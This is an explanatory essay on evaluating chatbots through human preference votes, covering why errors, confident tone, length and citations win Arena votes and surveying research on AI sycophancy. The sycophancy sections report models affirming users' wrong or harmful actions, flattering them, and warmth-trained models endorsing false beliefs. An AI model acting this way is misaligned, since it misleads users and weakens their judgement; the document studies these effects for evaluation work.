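Low agreement between raters has at least three possible causes, which call for different responses. Raters may be careless. They may find the question too difficult to judge, in which case they need more time, sources or expertise. Or they may have different tastes, in which case more training won't help and averaging their ratings will hide real differences between groups.

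Showing raters some pairs twice, with the sides swapped, helps to show why they disagree. Raters with firm but different tastes will disagree with each other but repeat their own choices, while those who are guessing will often contradict themselves. A few easy pairs, such as a sensible answer next to one about the wrong topic, can show who isn't paying attention. If raters pass those checks but contradict themselves elsewhere, the other pairs are probably too difficult to judge or too close in quality.

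High agreement between raters doesn't prove that their ratings are good, because they may all miss the same error. Chiang and colleagues found that much of the disagreement between their fact-checking graduate students came from prompts with no single right answer, so some disagreement is legitimate.

### Two votes out of 57,000

Even a very large number of votes can leave the top places uncertain. Huang and colleagues looked for the smallest number of votes whose removal would change a ranking. In an older set of 57,477 Arena votes, removing two moved one version of GPT-4 from first place to second, behind another version. Removing three changed the top five.

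In both votes, the second-placed model lost to opponents ranked far below it, at 43rd and 45th. A loss to a much weaker opponent lowers a rating more than a loss to an equal, so these two votes had an unusually large effect. Tamara Broderick, the study's senior researcher, suggested in MIT's account that people casting such votes may have clicked the wrong button, not paid attention or been unsure which answer was better.

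This tests the worst case. Removing two votes at random would almost never change the leader. The result mainly shows that the top two models were practically tied, so their ranks alone gave almost no reason to choose one over the other. It doesn't suggest that the model ranked 43rd might be the best.

MT-bench, whose raters were mostly graduate students, was much more stable. Changing its top model required removing 83 of 2,575 votes according to MIT's account, or 92 of 3,355 according to a version of the paper, about 3% in both cases. Huang and colleagues suggest that expert raters and carefully written questions may explain the difference. But MT-bench covered only six models, and rankings are more stable when the gaps between ratings are wider. Its ranking also remained fairly stable when a language model did the judging (changing the top model required removing 40 of 2,400 votes, or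 1.7%), so expert raters can't be the whole explanation.

They recommend asking raters how confident they are, using prompts that separate the systems better, and improving the quality of the votes. A ranking could also show models as tied when the votes can't reliably separate them.

### Different prompts, different people

A stable overall ranking may still be wrong for a particular use. Jung and colleagues sorted Arena prompts into 53 types and compared the ranking for each with the overall one. The correlation, where 1 means an identical order, was above 0.93 for home maintenance and for servers and storage, but only 0.76 for simple factual questions, 0.70 for building web pages and 0.60 for data processing. None of the eight Claude models ranked in the overall top 20, yet three were in the top five for data processing, so a company choosing a model for spreadsheet work from the overall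 top 20 would have missed them.

Rankings may vary even more between people than between prompts. In *Personalized Benchmarking*, Gârbacea, Wang and Tan (2026) calculated a separate ranking for each of 115 active Arena users. The average correlation between a user's ranking and the overall ranking was only 0.04 with the Bradley–Terry model, but 0.43 with Elo ratings, which change slightly after each vote.

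The evidence for the researchers' conclusion that overall rankings fail most individuals is weaker than it looks. Some users cast only 25 votes on a set of 20 models, so each model would appear in two or three of their comparisons on average. Rankings made from so few votes would differ a lot even if everyone had the same taste. The two methods also gave very different results from the same votes, which suggests that the individual rankings are unreliable. A better test would split each person's votes in half and check whether the two halves produce similar rankings, since dissimilar ones would mean that the person's ranking is mostly noise.

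### A protocol for separating preference from correctness

1. Decide in advance the smallest difference in win rate that would matter, and calculate the number of votes from it. Allow for ties and for several votes per person.
2. Take a sample of prompts from the people who will use the system. Keep those with checkable answers, and report how many you left out.
3. Collect both systems' answers and check them. Sort the pairs by whether both answers are right, only one is, or neither is, and keep abstentions separate. Include extra pairs with only one right answer.
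4. Recruit raters who resemble the intended users, and limit each to about ten pairs.
5. Randomly assign raters to vote with or without verified corrections. Hide the systems' names and randomize the sides.
6. Ask each rater to choose an answer, say how strong the preference is, and say whether each answer is acceptable. Ask a separate group which answer is more likely to be correct.
7. Repeat a few pairs with the sides swapped, and include a few with an obvious winner.
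8. Report the win rate for each type of pair, with and without corrections, using margins of error that allow for repeated raters and prompts. Use the pairs with two right answers to measure preference, and the pairs with one right answer to measure how often errors win.

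## Why wrong answers can win votes

Arena users sometimes vote for a wrong answer over a right one, even on mathematics problems. This can happen in at least three ways:

- **Missed errors.** The voter doesn't notice the error, so it costs the answer nothing.
- **Misleading cues.** The voter takes a confident tone, length or citations as evidence that the answer is true.
- **Other priorities.** The voter notices the error but cares more about something else, such as a clear layout.

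Suppose a user asks how long cooked rice keeps in the fridge. One answer gives a safe limit in a single line. The other says ten days, which is far too long, but adds a neat list of storage tips and three links. Three voters choose the wrong answer for different reasons. One doesn't know which figure is right and likes the tips. Another assumes that an answer with three links must be well researched. The third knows that ten days is wrong but mainly wanted advice on reheating.

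If voters don't notice an error, they judge the answer on its other qualities alone. Misleading cues are worse, because polishing a false answer makes people more likely to believe it.

### Telling the explanations apart

A vote alone doesn't show which explanation applies. To find out, an evaluator needs to ask voters which answer seems more likely to be correct, vary the wording of the same error, and show some voters a correction.

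| Explanation | Which answer voters think is correct | Effect of wording the same error more confidently | Effect of a correction on votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missed errors | They do no better than chance | No change in belief | Votes move to the right answer |
| Misleading cues | They favour the more polished answer | More people believe it | Votes move to the right answer |
| Other priorities | They identify the right answer | No change in belief | Votes barely change |

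The corrections study in the previous section can identify voters with other priorities, but it can't separate voters who missed the error from those swayed by misleading cues, because a correction gives both groups new information. An evaluator can test the effect of a confident tone by writing a plain and a confident version of the same wrong answer, with identical claims, and randomly assigning people to see one. None of the studies below collected all of these data, so each supports some explanations better than others.

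*What Do People Actually Want From AI?* (2026) includes a fact-check of 50 real conversations, most of which were about recommendations, emotions or opinions. The fact-check identified only 12 responses with factual claims, and nine of those had at least one error. Most of the errors were plausible, such as a slightly wrong number or an invented book by a real author. Users twice picked the response with the most errors.

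One user, an expert on Italian comics, kept challenging the chatbot until it made something up. Another dismissed correct answers about COVID vaccines as propaganda, so people can also misjudge an answer because of what they already believe. The sample is far too small to show how common such cases are.

### Errors in assertive text

*Plausibility as Failure* (2025) reports that evaluators recognized fewer errors as answers became more plausible and fluent. An earlier experiment shows that tone can have a large effect.

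In *Human Feedback Is Not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) started with 900 news summaries, product descriptions and how-to guides. Four language models wrote most of them, and the rest were the human-written originals. One group of crowdworkers marked each text for ten types of error, including factual mistakes, repetition and refusing a reasonable request. A different group gave each text an overall score from 1 to 5, using whatever criteria they thought important.

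The researchers then used Lasso regression, which drops factors that add little to the prediction, to estimate how much each type of error lowered the overall score. Refusals lowered scores the most. Factual errors and misrepresenting information in the request lowered them much less. The regression dropped four types of error, but these were so rare that the study could hardly have measured their effect.

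The low weight on factual errors could mean that people didn't care about them or didn't notice them. The crowdworkers who marked errors were told to check facts on Wikipedia or Google, but those who gave overall scores were not.

The researchers also included some texts that answered a different request, which made them irrelevant but no less true. Crowdworkers still marked them as having more factual errors, so a bad overall impression seems to have affected their judgement of the facts.

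In a second experiment, Hosking and colleagues gave models hidden instructions to write either cautiously or assertively. Crowdworkers marked errors in the texts as before, and the researchers carefully checked a sample themselves. The results exclude refusals.

| Instruction to the model | Texts in which crowdworkers found a factual error | Texts in which the researchers found one |
|---|---|---|
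| Write cautiously | 7.1% | 12.5% |
| None | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Write assertively | 2.2% | 24.6% |

The assertive texts had about twice the error rate of the cautious ones, but crowdworkers found errors in less than a third as many assertive texts as cautious ones. Their task was to find errors, so other priorities can't easily explain this. The assertive tone probably made them less suspicious.

The experiment has some weaknesses. The instructions changed what the models wrote as well as how they wrote it, and cautious texts tended to be shorter, with fewer claims to get wrong. The researchers checked 300 texts, about 60 for each of five sets of instructions, and they knew what they were testing. But the difference between 2.2% and 24.6% is so large that these problems are unlikely to explain all of it.

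People also gave higher overall scores to texts that others rated as more assertive (a correlation of 0.68). Assertiveness may not have caused the higher scores, since good answers may also sound more assertive. When people checked for errors first, their overall scores were more closely linked to the errors they had marked, which supports the earlier advice to ask for the overall vote first.

### Length as a sign of accuracy

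People say they value accuracy highly. *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) uses the PRISM dataset, in which 1,396 people first rated how important several qualities are in a chatbot. They gave being "factual and informative" an average of 88.7 out of 100, just below helpfulness. The same people then rated 29,347 responses from 21 models, usually comparing several answers to the same prompt.

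Of the 12 text features measured, length had the strongest association with ratings. A response one standard deviation longer than the others scored 5.56 points higher on a scale from 1 to 100, after accounting for the other features and the model that wrote it. Lists and headings added 1.93 points, and language typical of refusals or AI disclaimers subtracted 2.14.

People also perceived longer responses as more factual, although the association was small. The question asked about "factual and informative" responses together, and longer responses may well be more informative, so length wasn't necessarily a misleading cue. The researchers didn't check whether the responses were true, so their results can't show how often length made people believe an error.

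### Citations that don't support the claim

Citations are a more direct test because a checker can open the source and see whether it supports the claim. *Search Arena* (Miroyan, Wu and colleagues, 2025) collected 12,652 votes on chatbots that search the web. For about 800 conversations, a language model compared each cited page with the claim it was cited for and classified the page as supporting, contradicting or irrelevant.

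The researchers added counts of each kind of citation to a Bradley–Terry model, the rating method described in the previous section. A positive coefficient means answers with more citations of that kind tend to win more votes. The coefficient was 0.29 for supporting citations and 0.27 for irrelevant ones, so voters rewarded the two almost equally. Contradictory citations had no clear effect, which could mean that voters ignored them or that there were too few to measure an effect.

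Like most participants in the Theta experiment, most voters probably didn't open the sources. But an irrelevant citation doesn't make a claim false, and some voters may like having extra links to read. The votes also came from ordinary use, so answers with more citations may have been better in other ways.

Voters who know a subject may use citations more carefully. *SciArena* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) gathered more than 20,000 votes from researchers on answers about scientific literature. Supporting citations helped an answer win votes (coefficient 0.155), irrelevant ones hurt it, and the number of citations mattered little (0.039). However, SciArena differed from Search Arena in more than voter expertise, since it also removed bold text and bullet points and gave both models the same retrieved papers.

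### Confident answers and admitted uncertainty

Arena votes show a similar preference for confident answers. *Feedback Forensics* (Findeis, Kaufmann and colleagues, 2025) analysed 10,000 Arena conversations from the summer of 2024. A language model judged which answer in each pair showed more of a given trait, and the researchers compared its choices with people's votes.

The strength measure multiplies Cohen's kappa by the share of pairs in which one answer clearly shows more of the trait. Suppose one answer is clearly more confident in half of the pairs, and voters choose it in 60% of those. Kappa is then 0.2, and strength is 0.10. A negative strength means that voters tend to choose the answer that shows less of the trait.

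| Trait | Strength |
|---|---|
| More structured formatting | 0.17 |
| More verbose | 0.16 |
| More factually correct | 0.11 |
| More confident statements | 0.10 |
| Acknowledges limitations or uncertainty more | −0.05 |
| More concise | −0.09 |

Confidence was almost as strongly associated with winning as factual correctness was, but voters may not care about them equally. If both answers are usually correct, correctness will be only weakly associated with winning, even if voters nearly always reject the wrong answer when there is one.

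Voters may also have a good reason to dislike admitted uncertainty, since "I don't know" often gives the user no useful information. Still, a system like Assistant A could lose votes for abstaining, even though abstaining improves its net score.

Some of these preferences were only slightly weaker among experts. In another dataset that Findeis and colleagues examined, the preference for verbose answers had a strength of 0.37 in both samples of non-expert votes, and 0.30 and 0.32 in the two samples of expert votes.

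### What accuracy is worth in a vote

*The Value of Personalization in Large Language Model Responses* (Fradkin, Si and Zervas, 2026) measures accuracy and style for the same answers, which is necessary to compare the two directly. It covers 128,317 English-language Arena battles from June to August 2024 and April to July 2025. The researchers mainly wanted to find out how much users would gain if a platform matched answers to their tastes, so they first had to estimate what voters value.

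The language model GLM 5.2 scored every answer from 0 to 10 for factual accuracy, with instructions to ignore style and length. The average score was 7.5, and 40% of answers scored 10. An answer about the date of China's college entrance exam scored 5 because it gave the right dates for two years but a wrong general rule. An answer with a made-up timestamp for a video the chatbot couldn't watch scored 0.

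The researchers then estimated how much each feature adds to an answer's appeal, V. They included accuracy, 13 features of style and readability, and the model that wrote the answer. They also let the importance of these features vary between users, and let users reject both answers. If a user doesn't reject both, the chance of choosing answer X over answer Y is:

P(X beats Y) = 1 / (1 + e^−(V_X − V_Y))

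Two equally appealing answers each have a 50% chance of winning the vote. The table shows some results for a user with average tastes and an average prompt. The last row combines two of the published estimates.

| Comparison, with everything else equal | Difference in appeal | Win rate of the first answer |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of 10 against 7 | 0.29 | 57% |
| Accuracy of 7 against 3 | 1.0 | 73% |
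| One standard deviation longer against average length | 0.39 | 60% |
| With a table against without one | 0.16 | 54% |
| Accuracy of 7 and one standard deviation longer, against accuracy of 10 | 0.10 | 52% |

Accuracy affected votes more than anything else the researchers measured, but mostly because voters rejected very inaccurate answers, almost never choosing one that scored 0. Once an answer was mostly right, more accuracy gained it few votes, and extra length could make up for a minor error or an unsupported claim.

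Accuracy also mattered less on prompts where long, heavily formatted answers tend to win. When this tendency was one standard deviation stronger, a perfect answer's win rate against one scored 7 fell from 57% to 54%.

Users differed widely in how much weight they gave accuracy. The main model implies that 16% gave it none, while a user at the 75th percentile gave it 1.6 times the average weight. But the 16% depends on an assumption that nobody prefers less accurate answers. A version of the model without this assumption fitted about as well, and it implies that 10% of users mildly preferred less accurate answers.

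A version of the model with three groups of users predicted votes better than the main model. In that version, 35% of users gave accuracy almost no weight, 48% gave it about one-fifth of the average weight, and 17% gave it 5.3 times the average weight, so this last group accounts for about nine-tenths of the total weight on accuracy. The general conclusion that many voters pay little attention to accuracy is therefore safer than the exact figure of 16%.

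The study can't show why these users pay so little attention to errors. Fradkin and colleagues describe the differences between users as differences in taste, but someone who can't spot an error votes the same way as someone who doesn't care about it. The researchers also treated each battle as a separate voter, so some of the variation may come from the same people paying more attention in some battles than in others.

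The accuracy scores contain errors too. Claude Opus 4.8 rescored a sample and put 81% of answers in the same band as GLM had: low (0–3), middle (4–6) or high (7–10). But it kept only 46% of GLM's middle-band answers in that band. Random scoring errors would make accuracy seem less important to voters than it is. On creative prompts with nothing to verify, GLM scored consistency and following instructions instead, so "accuracy" doesn't always mean factual correctness.

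People choose whether to use Arena and whether to vote, and they may be more likely to vote when an answer suits their tastes. The models in the data are also well behind today's. Newer models may make fewer obvious mistakes, so voters would more often have to compare answers whose accuracy is hard to judge.

### How the less accurate assistant wins

Even voters who usually choose the right answer can rank the less accurate system first. The corrections study assumed that Assistant B won 60% of ordinary votes whichever assistant was right. Suppose instead that voters notice some errors. Each of the 200 questions gets one vote, and nobody votes for a tie.

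| Which answers were right | Questions | Votes for A | Votes for B | B's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both | 130 | 52 | 78 | 60% |
| Only A's | 30 | 18 | 12 | 40% |
| Only B's | 20 | 2 | 18 | 90% |
| Neither | 20 | 4 | 16 | 80% |
| All questions | 200 | 76 | 124 | 62% |

When only one assistant is right, it wins 36 of 50 votes (72%). But B wins 62% of all votes, which gives it an 85-point lead on the rating scale. A ranking based on these votes would put B first, even though A is more accurate and gives far fewer wrong answers.

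B finishes 48 votes ahead, mainly because both assistants are right on 130 questions, almost twice as many as all the others combined. Correctness can't decide those votes, so B's longer, more polished answers win most of them. Of B's 48-vote lead, 26 votes come from these questions, 12 from questions where neither assistant is right, and only 10 from questions where exactly one is right.

Even if voters had fact-checked the questions with one right answer and always chosen it, A would have won 30 of those votes and B 20, and B would still have led overall with 114 of the 200 votes, or 57%. B's lead doesn't mean that B is more accurate or that voters are careless.

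However, B does gain some votes from errors that voters miss or forgive. B wins 12 of the 30 votes when only A is right, while A wins only two of the 20 when only B is right. Polish may help B's wrong answers win votes, either by making them more believable or by giving voters something else to like.

A abstained on half of the 40 questions it didn't answer correctly. Some of B's 16 votes on the questions that neither A nor B got right may therefore have gone to a confident false answer over an honest "I don't know".

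Real Arena votes show a similar pattern. Among the battles Fradkin and colleagues studied that ended in a win or a tie, about two-thirds had both answers in the same broad accuracy band. If models improve while the questions stay equally easy, more pairs will have two right answers, and style will decide a larger share of the votes.

### When a vote for style is a good vote

Style can make an answer better. A table makes it easier to compare three phone plans, and numbered steps make a recipe easier to follow while cooking. If two answers are correct, a user who picks the clearer one isn't making a mistake.

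Length can also reflect real quality. *RSI Arena* (Huang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) had ten AI agents each train a chatbot from the same base model, then had people compare the chatbots' answers blind. The longer answer won 72% of the votes that picked a winner. Its share rose from 57% when the answers were similar in length to 81% when one was more than 6.7 times as long as the other.

Some of the short answers were probably too short to be useful. The lowest-rated chatbot's median answer was 473 characters long, and 21% of its answers had fewer than 150. The researchers concluded that people preferred complete, detailed answers. The votes alone can't show how much of the extra length was padding.

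People also vary in how much length they want. In the PRISM data, Chen and colleagues found that people who asked for shorter answers in other conversations gave length less weight in their ratings. In Search Arena, length was less than half as strongly associated with votes on simple factual questions (0.156) as it was overall (0.334). This suggests that voters don't treat length only as a sign of truth, since they reward it less when they just want a fact.

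Votes do carry information about correctness. In Fradkin and colleagues' data, when two answers had different accuracy scores, the more accurate one won 58% of the time, counting a tie as half a win. This rose to 64% when the scores fell in different bands. In *RSI Arena*, the chatbots' progress on benchmarks correlated with their human ratings at 0.73, although ten chatbots are too few to measure this precisely.

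Votes can reveal problems that a correctness test misses. The chatbot with the best score on the AIME 2026 mathematics exam came eighth of ten in the human ratings. It sometimes reasoned for so long that it ran out of space, and the website had to make it give a final answer. The human ratings included answers cut short in this way.

A small preference for accuracy can add up over thousands of votes if the systems have similar styles. But if one system's answers are consistently longer, the advantage of length adds up too. Fradkin and colleagues estimate that an answer one standard deviation longer gains 0.39 in appeal, while a perfect answer gains only 0.29 over one scored 7. To match a rival whose answers are that much longer, a system could need an average accuracy advantage larger than the gap between a 7 and a perfect score.

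## How agreement and warmth affect approval and accuracy

The appeal of agreement depends on what the user already thinks, whereas a neat table looks much the same to everyone. For example, "You were right to leave early" will please the guest who walked out of a party and annoy the host. Sycophancy means agreeing with, validating or flattering users beyond what the facts warrant.

A preference study can easily miss the effect of agreement on approval. Suppose half the raters side with the guest in a dispute and half with the host, and 70% of each group vote for the answer that takes their side. Each answer then gets 50% of the votes, so agreement seems to make no difference. But a chatbot that told each user they were right would win 70% of the votes in both groups. Raters who judge other people's conversations are also a poor guide to this effect, since many have no stake in who was right.

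In *Effects of Personality- and Opinion-Alignment in Human-AI Interaction* (Eder, Lechner and Jakesch, 2026), 1,000 people talked to assistants with particular personalities and opinions. They consistently preferred assistants that shared their opinions, and found them more trustworthy. People may not realize that they are rewarding agreement. Hedrih (2026), in *Sycophantic chatbots inflate people's perceptions that they are "better than average"*, reports that participants in experiments by Steve Rathje and colleagues thought sycophantic chatbots were unbiased and disagreeable ones highly biased. A questionnaire item about fairness or honesty could therefore partly measure whether the chatbot took the user's side.

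### Advice about personal conflicts

A chatbot can validate users without endorsing any factual claim. If someone writes "I think I did something wrong" and the chatbot replies "You did what's right for you", it contradicts the user's words but still flatters them. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) call this social sycophancy in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*. They measured how often 11 models endorsed what a user had done or planned to do, counting only replies that clearly took a position.

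On 3,027 requests for advice, people endorsed the user's action 39% of the time, and the average model endorsed it about 87% of the time. The reported 48% difference is in percentage points, since The Decoder puts the models between 38 and 55 points above the human rate. The researchers' headline figure, that models affirmed users 49% more often than people did, is also easy to misread as a relative increase.

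The other two sets of prompts were about more doubtful behaviour. One contained 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they were in the wrong, and the community had decided that every one of these posters was. The models sided with the user in 51% of cases. The other set contained 6,560 statements about harmful behaviour, such as copying a former supervisor's signature onto a document, and the models endorsed 47% of the actions.

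Cheng and colleagues then ran three preregistered experiments with 2,405 people. In the first two, participants imagined themselves in one of four dilemmas from the Reddit forum and read a reply that either affirmed or disapproved of their actions. In the third, they recalled a real conflict of their own and discussed it with a chatbot for eight rounds. The affirming chatbot endorsed users about as often as commercial systems do.

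The table shows how much the affirming replies changed average ratings on seven-point scales, compared with the disapproving ones.

| Rating | First imagined-dilemma study (804 people) | Second imagined-dilemma study (801 people) | Real conflict (800 people) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Belief that one was in the right | +2.07 | +1.55 | +1.03 |
| Willingness to apologize or make amends | −1.34 | −1.04 | −0.49 |
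| Quality of the reply | +0.64 | +0.90 | +0.46 |
| Trust in the adviser's competence | +0.47 | +0.68 | +0.43 |
| Trust in the adviser's integrity | +0.61 | +0.68 | +0.45 |
| Willingness to return for advice | +0.83 | +0.96 | +0.61 |

People gave higher ratings to the replies that made them less willing to repair the relationship. The replies affected people's own judgement less in real conflicts than in imagined ones, probably because people already had settled views about their own lives. In the third study, the effect on making amends could plausibly be from 0.22 to 0.75 points. Participants also wrote letters to the other person in the conflict, and 75% of those who had received disapproving replies apologized or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had received affirming ones.

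In the second experiment, the researchers told some participants that the reply came from a person and others that it came from an AI. Participants trusted replies labelled as human more, but the label made no detectable difference to how much a reply changed their minds.

The study had no group that received neutral advice or no advice, so it can't show how much of each difference came from affirmation making people surer of themselves and how much from disapproval making them think again. Cheng and colleagues did try neutral replies, but found that people often read them as approval.

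### Thirty decisions and a group without a chatbot

In *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, Conlon and Schwardmann (2026) gave about 1,500 US adults ten decisions each from a set of 30, including how to invest money, how much to give a stranger and how much tax someone owes. Most of the decisions had real money at stake. Participants first said which way they were leaning. For each decision, the researchers then randomly assigned them to decide without help, to chat with an ordinary chatbot for a few minutes, or to chat with one instructed to make them feel confident about their leaning.

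The ordinary chatbot was sycophantic. About 62% of the arguments it raised supported the user's leaning, and it tended to agree with and flatter users on all 30 tasks. If users took its responses at face value, those with opposing leanings should have ended up further apart. Conlon and Schwardmann surveyed 249 researchers, and 82% predicted this would happen.

To measure the effect, they compared final choices with and without the chatbot, separately for people who leaned towards a higher number and people who leaned towards a lower one:

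Change in gap = effect on those leaning up − effect on those leaning down

= −0.113 − 0.103 = −0.216 standard deviations

The chatbot moved both groups towards the middle, closing about a fifth of the gap between their average choices, which was 1.03 standard deviations without it. The researchers found at least weak evidence of convergence on ten tasks and of divergence on only one, in which people said what they would pay for two bags of coffee.

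Two people can converge on a bad decision. But on tasks with a correct answer, people who used the ordinary chatbot were also more accurate, by 0.12 standard deviations. On the other tasks, which had no correct answer to check against, they became more confident that they had chosen well.

The most likely explanation is that the chatbot gave people useful information along with the flattery. Choices converged more in conversations where it mentioned more objective facts. Users may also have learned to discount some of the praise. Choices converged less among people who used AI less than weekly, which fits this idea but doesn't prove it.

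The more sycophantic chatbot raised supporting arguments 77% of the time, and the convergence almost vanished (−0.033 standard deviations, indistinguishable from zero). On five-point scales, participants rated it 0.07 points less useful and 0.03 points less enjoyable than the ordinary chatbot, and they were 1.5 percentage points less likely to choose the same chatbot again. These differences are tiny, and the last might be due to chance. They are good evidence that people didn't want more sycophancy than the ordinary chatbot gave them, but weak evidence that they disliked it.

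### Liking the chatbot and learning from it

Lee (2026), in the Korean article *맞장구치는 AI를 고르는 건 사람이다*, describes a third experiment, by Hall and Hart, in which 438 people each discussed a relationship problem with an ordinary chatbot, one that validated them or one that challenged them. People who talked to the validating chatbot liked it more, enjoyed the conversation more and were keener to use it again. Those who talked to the challenging chatbot felt they had learned more and wrote longer, more developed replies.

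People enjoyed the ordinary chatbot about as much as the validating one and put about as much thought into their replies. However, the experiment covered only one conversation about one kind of problem, and people who feel they have learned something do not necessarily make better decisions. People might also write more to a challenging chatbot because they are defending themselves.

### Why the findings differ

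The results of the three experiments seem to conflict on whether sycophancy harms judgement and whether people like it. Much of the conflict arises because the researchers compared different things.

| Study | Topic | Conditions | Main measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheng and colleagues | Personal conflicts | Affirming or disapproving replies | Beliefs, intentions and ratings of the adviser |
| Conlon and Schwardmann | 30 decision tasks | No chatbot, an ordinary one or a more sycophantic one | Choices, mostly with money at stake |
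| Hall and Hart | Relationship problems | Validating, challenging or ordinary chatbot | Liking, reported learning and written replies |

Like Cheng and colleagues, Conlon and Schwardmann found that more agreement kept people closer to their original view. Their more sycophantic chatbot left opposite-leaning users about 0.18 standard deviations further apart than the ordinary one did. But they also included a group without a chatbot, which let them show that ordinary, moderately sycophantic advice could still be better than none. Without that group, their results would have looked much more like those of Cheng and colleagues.

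The amount of agreement also matters. Cheng and colleagues compared approval with disapproval, while Conlon and Schwardmann compared a lot of agreement with even more. People could easily prefer approval to criticism and still find constant approval unhelpful. Hall and Hart's results fit this, since their ordinary chatbot was already about as enjoyable as the validating one.

The topic probably matters too, but this is harder to establish. A chatbot can explain a tax schedule to someone who has misread it, but when a user describes a quarrel, the chatbot has heard only one side and the user has a reputation to protect. Conlon and Schwardmann found no significant difference between moral and non-moral tasks, but none of their tasks asked people to judge something they had done themselves. They accept that sycophancy might do more harm on subjects closer to people's identity.

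Tech Policy Press' *What Research Says About AI Sycophancy* describes a study in which Rathje and colleagues asked people about political issues such as gun control and abortion and assigned them to an unprompted, validating or disagreeable chatbot. Conlon and Schwardmann report that the standard chatbots in that study had no effect on people's attitudes, while those designed to validate or challenge people sometimes changed them. This suggests that a chatbot's instructions can affect attitudes even when the topic stays the same.

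Finally, the studies differ in how much they relied on attitudes and on behaviour. Georgia Tech's *AI Shouldn't Try to Be Your Friend* describes experiments in which people rated humanlike agents more highly but were more likely to comply with robotic-sounding ones. Cheng and colleagues mostly measured ratings and intentions. Their letters are closer to behaviour, but they did not follow up with participants to see who apologized.

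I think the evidence supports the fairly narrow conclusion that people prefer being affirmed to being told they were wrong, and that extra agreement makes them less likely to change their minds. It doesn't show that an ordinary chatbot leaves them worse off than getting no advice. The best way to find out would be to repeat the real-conflict experiment with an ordinary chatbot and a group that gets no advice.

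### Training a model to sound warm

Developers may unintentionally increase sycophancy by making a chatbot friendlier. Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026), in *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, tested this on five models that are now old, including GPT-4o and two versions of Llama. They instructed GPT-4o to rewrite 3,667 chatbot replies in a warmer style while keeping the meaning and facts unchanged. They then trained each model on the rewritten replies and compared it with its original version.

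The warm models made more mistakes on general knowledge, common misconceptions, conspiracy theories and medicine. In an example from the University of Oxford's *Friendly AI chatbots make more mistakes*, an original model and its warm version were asked whether Hitler escaped to Argentina in 1945. The original answered that he had died in Berlin. The warm version invited the user to explore an "intriguing piece of history" and said that declassified documents supported the idea of an escape.

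Ibrahim and colleagues summarize the increase in error rates as 10 to 30 percentage points, but most of the averages across models and tasks are close to 10 points or lower.

| What the message contained | Extra errors by warm models |
|---|---|
| Question only | 7.4 points |
| Question and admiration or deference towards the chatbot | 5.2 points |
| Question and an emotion (happiness, sadness or anger) | 8.9 points |
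| Question and sadness | 11.9 points |
| Question and a wrong opinion | 11.0 points |
| Question, a wrong opinion and an emotion | 12.1 points |

Overall, the warm models were about 40% more likely than the original models to affirm a user's false belief. The extra errors were most common when users sounded sad, which is worrying because people often turn to a friendly chatbot when they are upset.

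Any further training can damage a model, so the researchers also trained three of the models on cold versions of the same replies, which were direct and unemotional. The cold models' error rates ranged from 3 percentage points higher than the originals' to 13 points lower. This makes it unlikely that training alone caused the warm models' decline in accuracy, although the warm and cold replies might have differed in more than warmth. The warm models' answers were also shorter, but adjusting for length only reduced the average increase in error rate from 7.4 points to 7.0. Instructing a model to be warm, without further training, sometimes had a similar effect, but it was weaker and less consistent.

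This result is compatible with the first experiment by Cheng and colleagues, in which a warm, humanlike tone made no detectable difference to participants' judgement of the conflict. That experiment kept the position of each reply fixed and changed only its tone, whereas Ibrahim and colleagues let the model write its own answers, and training it for tone changed what it said. One possible reason is that people who write warmly also tend to avoid contradicting each other, and models learn the two habits together.

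Warmth can also make the resulting errors harder to catch, because people trust conversational chatbots more even when the chatbots are wrong (McVerry, 2026, *Chatty chatbots can mislead users, but verification tools help, researchers find*).

### Why standard benchmarks barely showed the decline

Ibrahim and colleagues also tested the models on three standard benchmarks. MMLU contains multiple-choice questions on many subjects, GSM8K contains mathematics problems, and AdvBench tests whether a model refuses harmful requests. The warm models scored about the same as the originals, except that the smallest one lost 8.6 points on MMLU. A developer relying on these benchmarks would have concluded that the friendlier personality was harmless.

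The questions in these benchmarks don't express sadness or state a user's beliefs, so the model has no one to comfort or agree with. Tone is also less likely to affect the answer when the model has to choose from fixed options or do a calculation, and refusing a dangerous request has little to do with getting facts right.

This can't be the whole explanation, because the warm models also made more mistakes on factual questions that expressed no opinion or emotion. Ibrahim and colleagues say they don't know exactly which features of a task cause the problem. Until that is known, it makes sense to retest a system on open-ended factual questions after any change to its personality, even if its benchmark scores haven't changed.

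### The same question with opposite opinions

To detect sycophancy, an evaluator can ask the same question in several separate conversations, changing only the opinion that the user expresses. Agreement alone isn't evidence of sycophancy, since the user may be right. In the repeated-pressure tests described earlier, the user instead argues after getting an answer.

Each question with a known answer needs only three versions: one with no opinion, one with a correct opinion and one with a wrong opinion. Assistants A and B might give these results on their 200 questions.

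| What the user says | A's right answers | B's right answers |
|---|---|---|
| No opinion | 160/200 = 80% | 150/200 = 75% |
| A right opinion | 170/200 = 85% | 190/200 = 95% |
| A wrong opinion | 150/200 = 75% | 100/200 = 50% |
| Gap between right and wrong opinions | 10 points | 45 points |

B is more accurate than A when the user is right and much less accurate when the user is wrong, so it would be least useful to people who are often wrong. If more than about 71% of users' opinions were right, B would be more accurate overall, mainly because it repeats what people already believe. An evaluator who tested the assistants only with well-informed users would miss B's poor accuracy when users are wrong.

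Many requests for advice have no correct answer to check against. Conlon and Schwardmann's method still works for these because it compares which arguments a chatbot gives to users with different preferences. Suppose users are deciding how much extra work to take on. If the chatbot mentions the good pay to 60% of those who want more work but only 31% of those who want less, the difference is 29 percentage points. In their experiment, the average difference was also 29 points for the ordinary chatbot, and it was 59 points for the more sycophantic one.

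The researchers also sent 60 opening messages, two with opposite leanings for each task, to 102 other models, including recent ones such as Claude Fable 5.1. Every model gave more supporting than opposing arguments on average, but they found no significant trend since 2024. About three-quarters of the models were less sycophantic than the ordinary chatbot in the experiment. A separate language model counted the arguments, but its ratings correlated strongly with human ratings of a sample of the experiment's conversations.

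An evaluator can describe the same quarrel from each person's point of view. A chatbot that tells both people they were entirely in the right has contradicted itself, whoever was to blame. The two accounts need to contain the same facts, because a chatbot can reasonably give different advice to people who describe different events.

### Adding emotion to factual questions

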